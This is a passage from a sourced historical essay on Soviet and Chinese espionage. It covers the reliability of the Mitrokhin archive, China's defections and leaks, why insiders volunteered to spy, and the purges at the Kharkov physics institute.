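Knight (2000) complained that writers and readers had relaxed the usual scholarly standards for books based on KGB archives. A reviewer in the American Historical Review doubted that a loner with growing anti-Soviet views could have copied so much and carried it abroad without the KGB noticing. The review concluded, "It may all be true. But how do we know?" (quoted in Gibbs, 2006, *Reliability of Soviet defector's allegations is open to question*).

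The reviewer's doubts about the smuggling are fairly weak, because Tolkachev carried whole documents out of a secret institute under his coat. Knight's objection is harder to answer, because Andrew was then the only historian allowed to see the archive.

There is good evidence that the notes are genuine. MI6 and MI5 tested them against espionage cases that MI5 already knew about, which a forger would have struggled to identify. The Washington Examiner's *No More Secrets* reports that Swiss authorities dug near Berne at the exact spot Mitrokhin had given and found a KGB container of radio equipment and explosives. Norwood admitted to a BBC journalist that she had worked for the KGB. Open Forum's *Reopening the Mitrokhin archive* reports that Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB general, said he was "stunned by the accuracy" of the accounts of operations he had taken part in. In Hansard (2000), the record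 of Parliament, the prime minister declared the authenticity of the information "proved beyond doubt".

Mitrokhin's notes are strong evidence of what the KGB recorded but weaker evidence of what happened, because an accurate copy can repeat a false report. In December 1963 the KGB's deputy chairman told the party's Central Committee that three Texas oil magnates were behind President Kennedy's assassination, citing a source from Polish intelligence. One of the three, Sid Richardson, had died in 1959. KGB officers also had reasons to exaggerate their successes, so a name in a file does not prove that the person knowingly spied.

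### The papers since 2014

The Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge opened *The Papers of Vasiliy Mitrokhin (1922–2004)*, which are all in Russian, to researchers in 2014. Historians can now compare Andrew's books with the typescripts behind them, but they still can't check the typescripts against the handwritten notes, or the notes against the KGB's files, which remain closed in Moscow. The centre says it cannot establish whether the information in the papers is true.

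The opening has therefore settled less than one might expect. Corera's 2025 book adds detail about Mitrokhin's character and escape, but Ericson regrets that it has no footnotes, which makes its claims harder to trace. Gill Bennett, a former chief historian of the British Foreign Office, accepts the archive's value and calls it "still not fully exploited" in Engelsberg Ideas' *How Mitrokhin waged war from the archives*. Most individual entries still depend on Mitrokhin's word unless another source confirms them.

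### Why it took until 1992

Mitrokhin is not known to have contacted any foreign service while the Soviet Union existed. This protected him from spies such as Ames and Howard, who exposed many other agents but could not betray a man the CIA had never heard of. It also meant that his notes did the KGB no harm for years. Soviet restrictions on travel and foreign contacts did not stop him from copying files, but they made it very dangerous to deliver the copies.

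The delay helped the KGB. Norwood was still in contact with it when Mitrokhin began copying in 1972, but she had been retired for nearly two decades by the time MI5 read his notes. By then, agents who might have faced arrest in the 1970s had grown old or died.

But the delay ended only because the Soviet Union collapsed and the new borders were easier to cross, so we cannot infer from this case how long a surviving state could have kept the notes from its adversaries. If the Soviet Union had lasted until Mitrokhin died in January 2004, his notes might still have been under the dacha. Other clerks may also have made copies that never got out.

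## Defections and leaks from China's security apparatus

Historians know a good deal about Soviet defections and leaks because the state collapsed and many of its officers then talked. The People's Republic of China has not collapsed, and outsiders learn about its defections and leaks mostly from anonymous officials, court cases, China's own announcements and leaked documents. The CIA had several well-placed sources in Beijing around 2010, but China destroyed that network within about two years. The largest document leaks since then have come from local police and private contractors.

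### Yu Qiangsheng and Larry Wu-tai Chin

In July 1983, China set up its Ministry of State Security (MSS), which combines foreign intelligence with domestic counterintelligence. Yu Qiangsheng, a senior officer from an elite Communist family who led the ministry's North American operations, defected to the United States in 1985. By most accounts, he had been passing information to the CIA for years before he left.

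Early reports got his name wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Defector Reportedly Named Spy* (1986) calls him Yu Zhensan and describes him as a former head of the ministry's foreign affairs bureau. An unnamed American official told the newspaper that Yu's tip had exposed Larry Wu-tai Chin, a retired CIA employee. The CIA brought Yu out within about two weeks of Chin's arrest on 22 November 1985, but the official would not say whether it did so before or after the arrest.

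Chin had spied for China for more than 30 years. Marcus and Pichirallo (1985) reported in *Chin Believed Planted in U.S. as Spy* that investigators thought Beijing had planted him in the United States. He worked in the branch of the CIA that translated foreign news, but according to ProPublica the agency also let its translators read classified reports. Like Mitrokhin, he had an obscure job with wide access. American security never caught him while he was working there. A jury convicted him in February 1986, and he killed himself in jail two weeks later.

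The Chinese state seems to have treated Yu's family less harshly than the KGB treated Gordievsky's. Yu's brother, Yu Zhengsheng, joined the party's highest body, the Politburo Standing Committee, in 2012.

Major General Liu Liankun, a source for Taiwan in the Chinese army, reportedly told the Taiwanese that the missiles China fired into the sea near the island in 1996 carried no live warheads. Taiwan's president said much the same in public, and many accounts blame his remark for Liu's exposure. China executed Liu in 1999. In 2005 Chen Yonglin, a diplomat at the Chinese consulate in Sydney, defected to Australia and described how Chinese officials watched dissidents there.

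### The CIA network destroyed from 2010 to 2012

The New York Times published the first detailed account of the CIA's losses in May 2017, and the Taipei Times reprinted it. Four former officials told the New York Times that in 2010 the CIA knew more about the workings of the Chinese government than it had for years. The agency had recruited sources deep inside the bureaucracy in Beijing, and it believed some of them were disillusioned with official corruption. The information was dwindling by the end of that year, and by early 2011 senior CIA officers realized that their sources were disappearing.

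The CIA's sources may have included someone inside the Ministry of State Security. ORCA, an Indian research organization that studies China, writes that an assistant to Vice Minister Lu Zhongwei passed sensitive information to the CIA until the assistant was discovered in 2012.

Former officials disagree about the number of deaths. Those who spoke to the New York Times said China had killed at least a dozen sources by the end of 2012 and had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 in all. Three of them said one man was shot in front of his colleagues in the courtyard of a government building. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents*, published a year later, puts the number executed at around 30. That figure includes people in the sources' "orbit", which may account for some of the difference. But the officials it quotes say China eventually killed every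 source it detained, while the Times reported that some were imprisoned. The CIA got several sources out of the country, and its last officer to meet agents in China gave large sums of cash to those who stayed behind, hoping it would help them flee.

American investigators disagreed about the cause. Some were convinced that a spy inside the CIA had betrayed the network, and others thought China had broken into the agency's system for communicating with its sources.

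The suspected spy was Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer who had worked extensively in Beijing. According to court documents, the MSS paid him hundreds of thousands of dollars, and he stayed in contact with it until at least 2011. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2019 and received a 19-year sentence, but the case did not establish that he had exposed the network. Former officials told Foreign Policy that he could not have caused all the damage, because the CIA restricted information about its sources so tightly that he would not have known who they were.

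CIA officers communicated with new sources through a temporary, encrypted internet program, in case one of them was working for China, and with vetted sources through a separate main system. The main system was supposed to stay safe if China got hold of the temporary program, but a technical error connected the two. When the FBI and the NSA tested the temporary program, they found that a skilled intruder could use it to get into the main system. Some of the program's digital traces also led back to the CIA's website. The connection may have existed for only a few months, but according to Foreign Policy's sources, the Chinese broke in during that time.

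The CIA had first used the system in Middle Eastern war zones, where nobody watched the internet as closely as China did. Outside researchers have since found evidence that it was badly designed. In 2022 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, started from one website and traced 885 others that it believed the CIA had used for secret communication.

A joint CIA and FBI task force blamed a combination of causes, including careless work by CIA officers, which is the most plausible explanation. A broken communication system explains why the arrests were so fast and so accurate, since officials noticed that the MSS was "always pulling in the right people", but it doesn't explain how China found the system. Lee may have pointed the MSS to one source, whose computer it then seized. The ministry may also have sent the CIA a false volunteer, or noticed odd patterns in internet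 traffic. Once the MSS knew one agent, it could follow him to meetings, which would explain why it also caught sources who didn't use the system.

Chinese controls contributed more to these arrests than Soviet controls did to the arrests of 1985 and 1986, most of which followed from Ames's lists. China formed a special team from the MSS and military signals intelligence to crack the CIA's covert communications system. But the CIA made the team's job much easier, and the same Chinese controls had failed to stop the agency from building the network over several years.

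### Spies China has caught since

China has continued to announce spy cases. The Straits Times' *China sentences official to death for spying for foreign power* reports that on 23 November 2026 a social media account linked to the state secrets administration publicized the case of an official surnamed Ma. While Ma was posted abroad, a foreign intelligence officer befriended him, and Ma gave the officer sensitive material, including an internal telephone directory. A second officer then threatened to report Ma to the Chinese authorities unless he cooperated. Ma received more than one million yuan (about $150,000) and a laptop for sending information.

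Head Topics' *China Sentences Official Ma to Death for Spying and Leaking State Secrets* adds that after returning to China, Ma picked out material from classified papers during the day, wrote it up at home in the evening and sent it through websites. If so, he evaded document controls much as Mitrokhin had, by copying information rather than taking the papers. The same article calls Ma a ministerial-level official, but the Straits Times says the announcement did not give his rank.

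In March 2025 Chinese authorities disclosed a death sentence for a former research institute employee surnamed Liu. A month later a former employee of a military research institute received a life sentence for selling secret documents, according to ORCA. These announcements are meant as warnings, and outsiders cannot check the details. They are still good evidence that officials and researchers have kept selling secrets, because a government has little reason to invent embarrassing failures of its own security.

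### The CIA's recruitment videos

The CIA has been trying to rebuild its network, partly by advertising. In May 2025 it released Mandarin videos about fictional party officials, with instructions for contacting the agency safely. A Reuters report in L'Orient Today, *CIA makes new push to recruit Chinese military officers as informants*, describes another video, from February 2026, in which a disillusioned mid-level officer concludes that his superiors' power rests on lies. The CIA released that video a few weeks after China announced an investigation of its top general, Zhang Youxia.

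An unnamed CIA official told Reuters that the earlier videos had "reached millions of people and inspired new sources", but gave no details. The Washington Times (2026) reported that by March 2026 the videos had more than 100 million views on YouTube, 82 million of them for two videos released in the previous 30 days.

View counts are poor evidence of recruitment. China blocks YouTube, so viewers there need software to get around the censorship, and the totals include viewers elsewhere. The CIA says it is confident that the videos reach people in China. Even if it is right, few viewers will know any secrets, and some will be counterintelligence officers. The Washington Times noted that outsiders did not know whether the campaign had produced any recruits.

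ORCA doubts that the CIA could make full use of new volunteers, since the Trump administration planned in May 2025 to cut 1,200 of the agency's jobs. It suggests that the videos may be meant more to unsettle Xi Jinping, China's leader, than to recruit anyone, though they could do both. The CIA must also work out which volunteers the MSS has sent. The same worry about planted volunteers made it ignore Tolkachev for a year. If the campaign has brought in a good source, however, the CIA has good reason to keep that secret, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that the campaign has failed.

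### The accusation against Zhang Youxia

Zhang Youxia was vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and ranked second only to Xi in the military. On 24 January 2026 the defense ministry announced that he and General Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, were under investigation for serious violations of discipline and law.

Lingling Wei and Chun Han Wong then reported in The Wall Street Journal that Zhang was accused of leaking information about China's nuclear weapons program to the United States and of taking bribes. They cited people familiar with a briefing that some of the highest-ranking officers attended on the morning of the announcement. Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 1/27/26* (2026) reprints the article's opening paragraph.

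If the newspaper's sources are right, Chinese officials made this accusation in private, but the accusation does not show that Zhang leaked anything. The briefing's organizers had a motive to make him look as bad as possible, because they had to explain to his fellow officers why Xi was removing him. No public evidence shows that the United States received nuclear data from Zhang.

The official findings, released on 21 September 2026, do not mention a leak. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports that investigators found the two men had formed cliques, been disloyal and dishonest to the party, and taken huge bribes for helping others get promoted. Xinhua's longer Chinese version, *张又侠、刘振立严重违纪违法被开除党籍军籍* (2026), adds that they had accepted improper gifts and failed to control their relatives and staff. Two days later, *坚定不移全面从严治党、全面从严治军* (2026), an editorial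 in the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, accused them of damaging the party's absolute leadership over the military, also without mentioning espionage or state secrets.

It is debatable how much the omission matters. Chinese prosecutors have publicly accused a very senior politician of leaking before, when they charged Zhou Yongkang, the party's former security chief, with deliberately disclosing state secrets. But he had given them to a Chinese associate, not a foreign power. Admitting that the country's top general had passed nuclear secrets to the United States would be far more embarrassing, and the government might prefer to convict him of bribery. Still, the findings adequately explain the general's fall without any leak.

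Other observers had offered political explanations well before September. In *What's Behind Xi Jinping's Purges?*, Mansoori (2026) calls the leak claim "highly controversial" and warns that it may distract from a power struggle. He thinks Xi removed Zhang because the general had too much independent influence in the army and may have been reluctant to attack Taiwan. The Taiwan explanation is speculative, but the concern about Zhang's influence fits the official charges of disloyalty and forming cliques.

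The party sent Zhang's case to military prosecutors. His expulsion also needed confirmation by the Central Committee, a body of about 200 senior members, which met in October. RTP's *China promove general responsável por combate à corrupção militar ao Politburo* reports that the committee ratified penalties against 34 officials, 16 of them military. By late November the authorities had apparently announced neither an indictment nor a trial. Zhang's case is therefore good evidence of distrust at the top of the Chinese military, but it is not a known leak.

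### Sources who may not have been genuine

In 1995 a man approached the CIA outside China with a secret Chinese document. A US House committee that investigated Chinese spying in the late 1990s reported that the document contained design information on the W-88, the most modern American nuclear warhead. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the man, but American analysts judged the warhead information to be real.

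Beijing's motive for giving away the document has never been clear. It may have wanted to impress the Americans with what it knew, or it may have chosen the wrong papers to make its false volunteer look convincing. In either case, the document revealed that China had obtained American secrets. The episode also showed that a man could bring genuine papers without being a genuine source. This weakens one argument for trusting Penkovsky, though he handed over far more material, and much of it concerned the Soviet Union's own weapons.

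Wang Liqiang, who sought asylum in Australia in 2019, said that he had worked for Chinese intelligence in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The Shanghai police said he was a convicted fraudster, which proves little, since they would have wanted to discredit a real defector too. But Wang was in his twenties and claimed to know about an implausibly wide range of operations. Taiwanese prosecutors investigated the Hong Kong businessman he had named as his boss and eventually charged him with money laundering instead of spying.

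A third story was almost certainly false. *High-level Chinese Defection Rumored* (Brazil and Stein, 2021) described claims on Twitter and in anti-communist Chinese media that Dong Jingwei, a vice minister of state security, had flown to the United States with his daughter. He would have been the highest-ranking defector in the history of the People's Republic. In 2023 Beijing appointed Dong to head its national security office in Hong Kong.

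### Files from police and contractors

Documents have revealed more to the public than human sources have. Four collections have been especially important.

| Collection | Size | How it got out | Evidence that it is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Cables, November 2019 | 24 pages | Uyghurs abroad passed it to journalists | Experts checked the format, language and a signature |
| Xinjiang Police Files, May 2022 | Thousands of files, including more than 5,000 photographs | A hacker broke into police computers in two counties | Data embedded in the photographs, and relatives abroad who recognized detainees |
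| i-Soon files, February 2024 | More than 570 files | An unknown person posted them on the website GitHub | Two employees confirmed the leak, and American indictments later described the same business |
| Great Firewall files, September 2025 | More than 500 gigabytes | Unknown | Researchers compared parts of them with trade records and other evidence |

The China Cables and the Xinjiang Police Files concern the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, in far western China. The government first denied the camps existed, then described them as voluntary training centers. The China Cables include a 2017 camp manual, approved by Xinjiang's top security official, that required staff to prevent escapes, double-lock doors and keep detainees under constant video surveillance. The China Cables also show that in one week of June 2017, a computer system flagged more than 24,000 people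 in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, and the authorities sent more than 15,000 of them to the camps.

An anonymous hacker gave the Xinjiang Police Files to the German scholar Adrian Zenz, who shared them with a group of news organizations. The files added detainees' names and photographs of 2,884 of them to the public evidence, and they also contain orders to shoot people who tried to escape. Zenz used the files to calculate that more than 12 percent of the adults in one county had been in a camp or prison in 2017 and 2018. China dismissed both leaks as fabrications or smears, but it did not produce genuine versions that differed from them.

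Satellite photographs and former detainees had already shown that the camps existed. The documents mattered because they exposed the rules and the officials' intentions about two years after the mass detentions began, a short delay by Soviet standards.

I-Soon is a company that hacked foreign governments for Chinese police and state security offices. Its leaked chats, contracts and sales material showed its targets and prices, along with employees' complaints about low pay. Some of the sales material probably exaggerates what the company could do. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged eight of its staff and two Chinese police officers, alleging that i-Soon's price was $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into.

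The Great Firewall is China's system for filtering the internet. The files leaked in 2025 came from Geedge Networks, a company that sells similar equipment, and from a Chinese Academy of Sciences laboratory that works with the company. They contained source code, work logs and internal messages. Researchers learned from them how Geedge's equipment detects software that people use to avoid censorship, and that the company had supplied filtering systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar.

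All this material came from a regional government, county police, two companies and an academic laboratory. Documents from the central leadership have leaked much less often. The main recent example is the Xinjiang Papers, 403 pages that a member of the Chinese political establishment gave to the New York Times in 2019. They include internal speeches in which Xi called for a struggle against terrorism with "absolutely no mercy". None of the large public leaks came from a weapons program.

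The published leaks tell us much more about the security of Chinese police computers than about that of China's nuclear designers. People who want to expose abuses go to journalists, who publish what they get, while someone who sells missile data goes to a foreign intelligence service, which hides it. The public did not know about Penkovsky's documents or Tolkachev's films while Western intelligence was receiving them. The published record therefore does not prove that China's leaders and weapons laboratories keep their secrets well.

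### Differences from the Soviet Union

Ordinary Chinese citizens can travel abroad far more easily than Soviet citizens could. Many officials and state employees must hand in their passports or ask permission to leave, and some AI researchers now face similar limits. But foreign services still have many more chances to meet Chinese people abroad, which is how Ma's career as a spy began. Someone in Mitrokhin's position in China who could travel freely would not need to wait for the state to collapse before defecting.

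Meeting a source inside China is much harder than it was in Soviet Moscow. CIA officers could reach Tolkachev because the KGB had too few people to follow every foreigner. China can track far more people through cameras, phone records and payment data, and can search those records long after a meeting. Even so, former officials told Foreign Policy that after 2012 CIA officers in China went back to older methods, including secret in-person meetings, because they no longer trusted the internet.

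The same technology creates new secrets to steal. A Soviet spy had to photograph papers one at a time, while a hacker who gets into a police network can copy a whole county's records from outside China. In 2022 an anonymous seller offered what he said was a Shanghai police database on about a billion people. Reporters phoned some of the people listed and confirmed their details, though nobody has verified the total.

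The size of the MSS is uncertain. *Ministry of State Security (China)*, an online encyclopedia entry, lists estimates of 110,000 and 800,000 employees, while ORCA gives roughly 480,000 for the KGB at its height. Even by the higher estimate, the MSS has about one employee for every 1,750 inhabitants, whereas the KGB had about one for every 600. The comparison is rough, because the KGB also guarded the borders and ordinary police do much of China's political surveillance. The MSS has also asked the public for help, opening a hotline in 2015 and offering rewards of up to 500,000 yuan in 2017.

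Corruption was common in the Soviet Union too, but Chinese officials have had access to far more money. In August 2026 a court sentenced Zhang Jianhua, a former deputy director of the defense industry regulator, to ten years in prison. According to The Straits Times' *China sentences former defence industry regulator to 10 years for graft* (2026), he took more than 55 million yuan between 2008 and 2025. Nothing suggests that he sold secrets, but he took illegal payments for years while working at a sensitive agency and continued after he retired.

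Foreign services can exploit this kind of corruption. The journalist Zach Dorfman has reported that the CIA paid the bribes its Chinese sources needed to win promotions that moved them closer to valuable secrets. Xi's anti-corruption campaign may have helped counterintelligence, since investigators examining officials' finances can find payments from abroad. But the campaign also gives officials who fear arrest a reason to flee the country.

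The Soviet Union had no private companies like i-Soon or Geedge. Harrison attributed much of Soviet secrecy to state ownership of almost the whole economy, and China has given up that advantage by using private companies for part of its security work. These companies have to market themselves to customers, and their badly paid staff can change jobs. Leaks from them are weak evidence about the state institutes that design China's weapons, where controls are presumably stricter. The cases of the two men sentenced in March and April 2025 are more relevant because both had worked at research institutes, but the authorities did not reveal which programs they had compromised.

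## Why people inside closed states volunteered

China's announcements about captured spies give the state's version of their motives, and the prisoners cannot reply. Sources from the Soviet bloc left a fuller record in notes, memoirs and the files of the services they betrayed. Six of the seven best known offered themselves to the West, and MI6 approached the seventh, Gordievsky, after hearing that he was disillusioned. State repression had given several of them grievances, but it is much harder to show that repression produced more spies than it deterred.

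### The motives on record

| Source | Motives given | Who gives them | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penkovsky | Blocked career, hatred of the regime, a new life in the West | The CIA, his Soviet prosecutors, his admirers | All of them had a case to make |
| Tolkachev | His wife's parents, dissident writers, recognition | His own notes and remarks to CIA officers | He was also negotiating his pay |
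| Gordievsky | The invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 | His memoir | He began spying at least five years later |
| Stiller | The same invasion, money, probably adventure | His memoirs and the Stasi's inquiry | He agreed to work for the Stasi two years after the invasion |
| Mitrokhin | What he read in the files, perhaps his demotion | Mostly his own account | He told it only after the Soviet collapse |
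| Vetrov | Disillusionment, a stalled career, revenge on the KGB | Western officials and biographers | He never reached the West to speak for himself |
| Polyakov | Reportedly the death of a son whom his superiors would not let American doctors treat | American intelligence officers | Outsiders cannot check it in the GRU's files |

Much of this evidence comes from people with a reason to make the motives look better. Someone who has betrayed his service would rather think he did it for freedom than for money, and so would the officers who ran him. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, warns that captured spies tend to view their past intentions generously, and she prefers evidence from the time of the spying.

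By that standard, Tolkachev's case is the best documented. Royden quotes a note from April 1979 in which Tolkachev credited the dissidents Alexander Solzhenitsyn and Andrei Sakharov with a significant role in his decision, though he knew neither man. He had started writing leaflets to send through the mail but decided they would be useless. He thought it senseless to join dissidents who knew foreign journalists, because he had a top-secret clearance and the slightest suspicion would have finished him. He also told at least one CIA officer, more than once, that the treatment of his wife's parents was a key factor. The authorities had executed her mother in 1938 and kept her father in a labor camp for many years, and her father died shortly after his release in 1955.

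Tolkachev also bargained hard. When the CIA approved a payment in rubles worth almost $100,000, he replied that by "six figures" he had meant six zeroes. He had heard on American radio that the Soviet Union would have to spend $3 billion to re-equip the MiG-25 after Belenko's defection, so he thought several million was a reasonable price for information on the new equipment. Two months later he admitted that this was unrealistic, accepted more than 100,000 rubles and said he would just store them. The CIA eventually agreed to pay him as much as the American president earned, with later raises, and to keep most of it in escrow until he left the country.

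Tolkachev said he wanted the money as proof that the CIA valued his work, and he suggested giving some of it to the families of persecuted dissidents. Royden accepts this explanation. It is believable because Tolkachev already earned nearly three times the average Soviet salary and could not have spent a fortune in Moscow without attracting attention, although money held in America would still have been useful to his family.

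Penkovsky had married a general's daughter and become a colonel at 31. Two weeks after his execution, the CIA (1963) reported in a memorandum that he was embittered because he felt the regime had not recognized his talents since that promotion. It added that his father's service against the Bolsheviks may have been one reason he rose no further. His Soviet trial focused on vanity and weak character, which let the government avoid discussing political motives. He was vain, though, and according to SPYSCAPE he asked for military rank in both the British and American armies and wanted to meet the Queen and the Kennedys.

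After Penkovsky's death, his admirers presented him as an idealist. *The Penkovsky Papers*, a supposed diary, came out in 1965. Burkett, in *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), notes that the CIA secretly arranged its publication and passed most of the profits to Penkovsky's family. *The Enigma of Penkovsky*, a newspaper review of the diary, quotes someone, evidently Wynne, calling him "an heroic figure" who believed in a cause. The Kirkus reviewer was less impressed and thought his claim to have acted for more than personal gain sounded like those of other people who had changed sides.

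### MICE and RASCLS

Intelligence officers have long summed up the reasons for spying as MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise and ego. Compromise means blackmail or other coercion, and ego includes revenge. Charney's *The Psychology of Espionage* (2014) traces the idea's first appearance in print to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States.

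None of the seven men seems to have spied because of blackmail. The French may have had a hold over Vetrov, because Prévost had helped him hide a car crash, but Vetrov volunteered about a decade later. The other three motives in MICE (money, ideology and ego) are so broad that they fit almost everyone. Burkett uses Penkovsky as an example of ideology because Penkovsky worked for little more than a promise that the West would look after him. But the CIA's 1963 memorandum points to ego, and a comfortable life in the West is also a form of payment. MICE is a useful checklist, but an officer cannot use it to predict which of two embittered colonels will spy.

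Burkett objects to MICE for a different reason. He thinks it teaches officers to look for weaknesses and to control agents through money, which can make a committed agent feel like hired help. He proposes replacing it with RASCLS, six principles of influence that the psychologist Robert Cialdini described:

- Reciprocation: people feel obliged to return a favor.
- Authority: they tend to comply with someone who seems powerful or expert.
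- Scarcity: they want something more if the chance may soon be gone.
- Commitment and consistency: once they have taken a small step, they tend to take further ones in the same direction.
- Liking: they are easier to persuade if they like the person asking.
- Social proof: they look to other people's behavior to decide what is right.

Burkett's best example is Popov, the GRU officer who began selling secrets to the CIA in Vienna. Under MICE, his motive was money, since he was supporting a wife and a mistress. But he earned only a few thousand dollars in all, which seems very little for the risk. According to Burkett, Popov's CIA officer, George Kisevalter, reminded him of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime. Kisevalter also helped him look competent at his job and encouraged his belief that the state had betrayed the Russian peasants.

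RASCLS describes what a recruiter does, so it works well for Popov but explains little about why people volunteer. The CIA had given Tolkachev no encouragement when he made his seven approaches. The framework is more useful for explaining why agents carry on. Tolkachev wrote that he had chosen a course that "does not permit one to move backward", which closely matches the RASCLS principle of commitment.

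Burkett is less convincing when he uses commitment and social proof to explain why Penkovsky kept spying as the KGB closed in. By then Penkovsky wanted to defect, and he may have continued only because he had no safe way to leave. Burkett also argues that RASCLS rests on decades of experiments, but the experiment he describes in most detail tested how people respond to a small request after a larger one. Nobody has shown experimentally that the principles predict who will commit treason.

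### What the state could not see

Repression should reduce spying, because it makes the consequences of getting caught severe. By his own account, Tolkachev decided to help the Americans several years before his first approach in January 1977, but he waited until his son was older because he knew what his family would face. Mitrokhin waited until the Soviet Union was gone. We know about these delays only because both men eventually acted, and others presumably waited all their lives.

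But repression also created some of the motives. The execution of Tolkachev's mother-in-law in 1938 helped turn him against the state about four decades later. Penkovsky's superiors may have held him back because of his father. If so, a practice meant to keep disloyal people out of important posts embittered a man who already had access to secrets. If open dissent had been legal, Tolkachev could have posted his leaflets and might never have thought of handing over radar designs.

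The economist Timur Kuran's theory of preference falsification helps explain why the KGB could not easily identify such people. Preference falsification means publicly supporting something one privately rejects. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) used it to explain why revolutions surprise even well-informed governments. Sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, for example, a CIA study found the Shah's position very secure.

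In Kuran's model, each person has a private preference *x* and a public one *y*, both on a scale from 0 (the government's program) to 1 (the opposition's). The person chooses *y* to get the most out of

V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is the reward for taking a public position, after subtracting any punishment. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which is greatest when *x* and *y* are the same. Let S be the share of people, weighted by their influence, whom he expects to support the opposition publicly. He will join them only if

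F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

where F and f are the rewards for backing the opposition and the government. Each side's reward grows with its public support. When S is close to zero, therefore, even people who hate the government may find it better to praise it. If something then makes the opposition look slightly larger, the most discontented people speak up, which makes S larger still and brings in others.

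A security file mainly records a person's outward behavior, which can hide disloyalty. Stiller, for example, became a party secretary months after he had offered to spy for West Germany. The KGB had good reason to trust Gordievsky, who came from a KGB family. Punishing dissent more harshly does not solve this problem and can make it worse, because when everyone conforms, the state cannot use conformity to judge loyalty.

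Kuran's theory explains why discontent was hard to see better than it explains why people chose to spy. It assumes that a single person has almost no effect on politics, so people consider only their own gains and losses. Tolkachev chose spying over leaflets because he thought he could have a large effect that way. A spy also doesn't need others to join him, and he can act on his private views while appearing loyal in public, as long as no one catches him.

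Grievances were also not a sufficient cause. Millions of Soviet citizens lost relatives to the purges, and many officers missed promotions, but very few became spies. Kuran warns that after a revolution it is easy to find causes that make it look inevitable. Investigators who already know that someone became a spy can just as easily find causes in that person's life that make the outcome look inevitable.

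### What American spies can tell us

Many Americans also volunteered to spy, though the United States had no comparable terror. The US Defense Personnel and Security Research Center, which studies how to keep untrustworthy people out of sensitive jobs, has collected 209 espionage cases dating from 1947 onward. Herbig sorts them by when the person started spying.

| | 1947–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–2015 |
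|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Main motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Main motive: disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Main motive: coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Stopped before passing anything on | 9% | 39% | 28% |

"Divided loyalties" means putting another country or cause first, and includes belief in communism. "Disgruntlement" means resentment, usually over treatment at work. The researchers assigned these motives from public sources such as press reports, and Herbig calls the judgments subjective. Ames, for instance, first sold secrets to pay his debts, but later said the money mattered because it showed that he "was not a failure". Tolkachev viewed his own salary in much the same way.

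The American figures show that people volunteer even without purges and closed borders. Money was the main motive for about half of the Americans, while none of the seven Soviet-bloc sources is known mainly for wanting it. This may reflect a difference between the two systems, since a Soviet citizen could buy little with a secret fortune. But the contrast could also come from how the two groups were selected.

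The American database consists mostly of people the authorities caught, including 54 who never managed to pass anything on. The seven Soviet-bloc sources are famous because they were productive, and their less successful equivalents would be in KGB files. About a fifth of the most recent American group did something other than classic espionage, such as leaking to the press or breaking export rules. Above all, a fair comparison of the two systems would need the number of spies per thousand people with access to secrets, which nobody can calculate because undetected spies are missing on both sides.

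### The volunteers who were turned away

The Soviet-bloc figures are even harder to interpret because Western services refused or ignored people who wanted to help. Penkovsky, Tolkachev, Stiller and Mitrokhin all had to try more than once before a Western service accepted them, and we know about them because they kept trying. In March 1978 Tolkachev told the Americans that his seventh approach would be his last if they did not respond.

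The CIA had some reason to be cautious, since the KGB did send false volunteers, known as dangles. But other reasons for its caution had little to do with whether Tolkachev was genuine. In early 1977 the incoming secretary of state was about to visit Moscow, and Washington wanted no incidents. A year later, headquarters apparently would not risk a meeting unless Tolkachev's information could do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union, and it judged that his first sample did not meet that standard.

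Dangles, fake volunteers sent by the KGB, protected Soviet secrets even when no American officer fell for one, because they made every real volunteer look suspicious. More people were willing to spy than ever became known agents, but no one can say how many more, because some of those the West turned away were working for the KGB and others never tried again.

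## What secrecy and purges cost Soviet science

The controls that made it so dangerous for Soviet citizens to contact the West also hindered Soviet scientists and officials. The same controls can make a program both hard to penetrate and slow. Soviet secrecy and the purges that went with it did substantial harm, though the best measurements come from the archive of one small republic. Leaders could shield a favored project from much of this harm, as they did with the atomic program.

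### The Kharkov institute

The Ukrainian Physico-Technical Institute opened in Kharkov (now Kharkiv) in 1928 and grew through the kind of foreign contact that the state later treated as espionage. Its first director, Ivan Obreimov, bought equipment in Europe and began hiring German and Austrian physicists. A Dutch colleague from Leiden brought platinum wire, solder and scale weights because the staff could not get good ones at home. In October 1932 the institute's physicists became the first in the Soviet Union to split an atomic nucleus with artificially accelerated protons. Shifman (2015), in *Introduction to Collection "Physics in a Mad World" (an Abridged Version)*, calls the institute the country's leading center of physics research before the purge.

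In 1937 the NKVD, the secret police, began arresting the staff. Alexander Weissberg, an Austrian engineer who was building a low-temperature research station there, later listed what happened to the heads of the eight departments. Tan'shyna reprints his list in *Titans of Ukraine*, and Shifman supplies most of the later details.

| Department | Head | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| Crystals | Ivan Obreimov | Arrest in July 1938 |
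| First low-temperature laboratory | Lev Shubnikov | Execution in 1937 |
| Second low-temperature laboratory | Martin Ruhemann | Forced departure for England |
| Nuclear physics | Alexander Leipunsky | Eight weeks in prison |
| X-rays | Vadim Gorsky | Execution in 1937 |
| Theory | Lev Landau | A year in prison |
| Low-temperature research station | Alexander Weissberg | Prison, then handover to the Gestapo |
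| Ultrashort waves | Abram Slutskin | Still at work |

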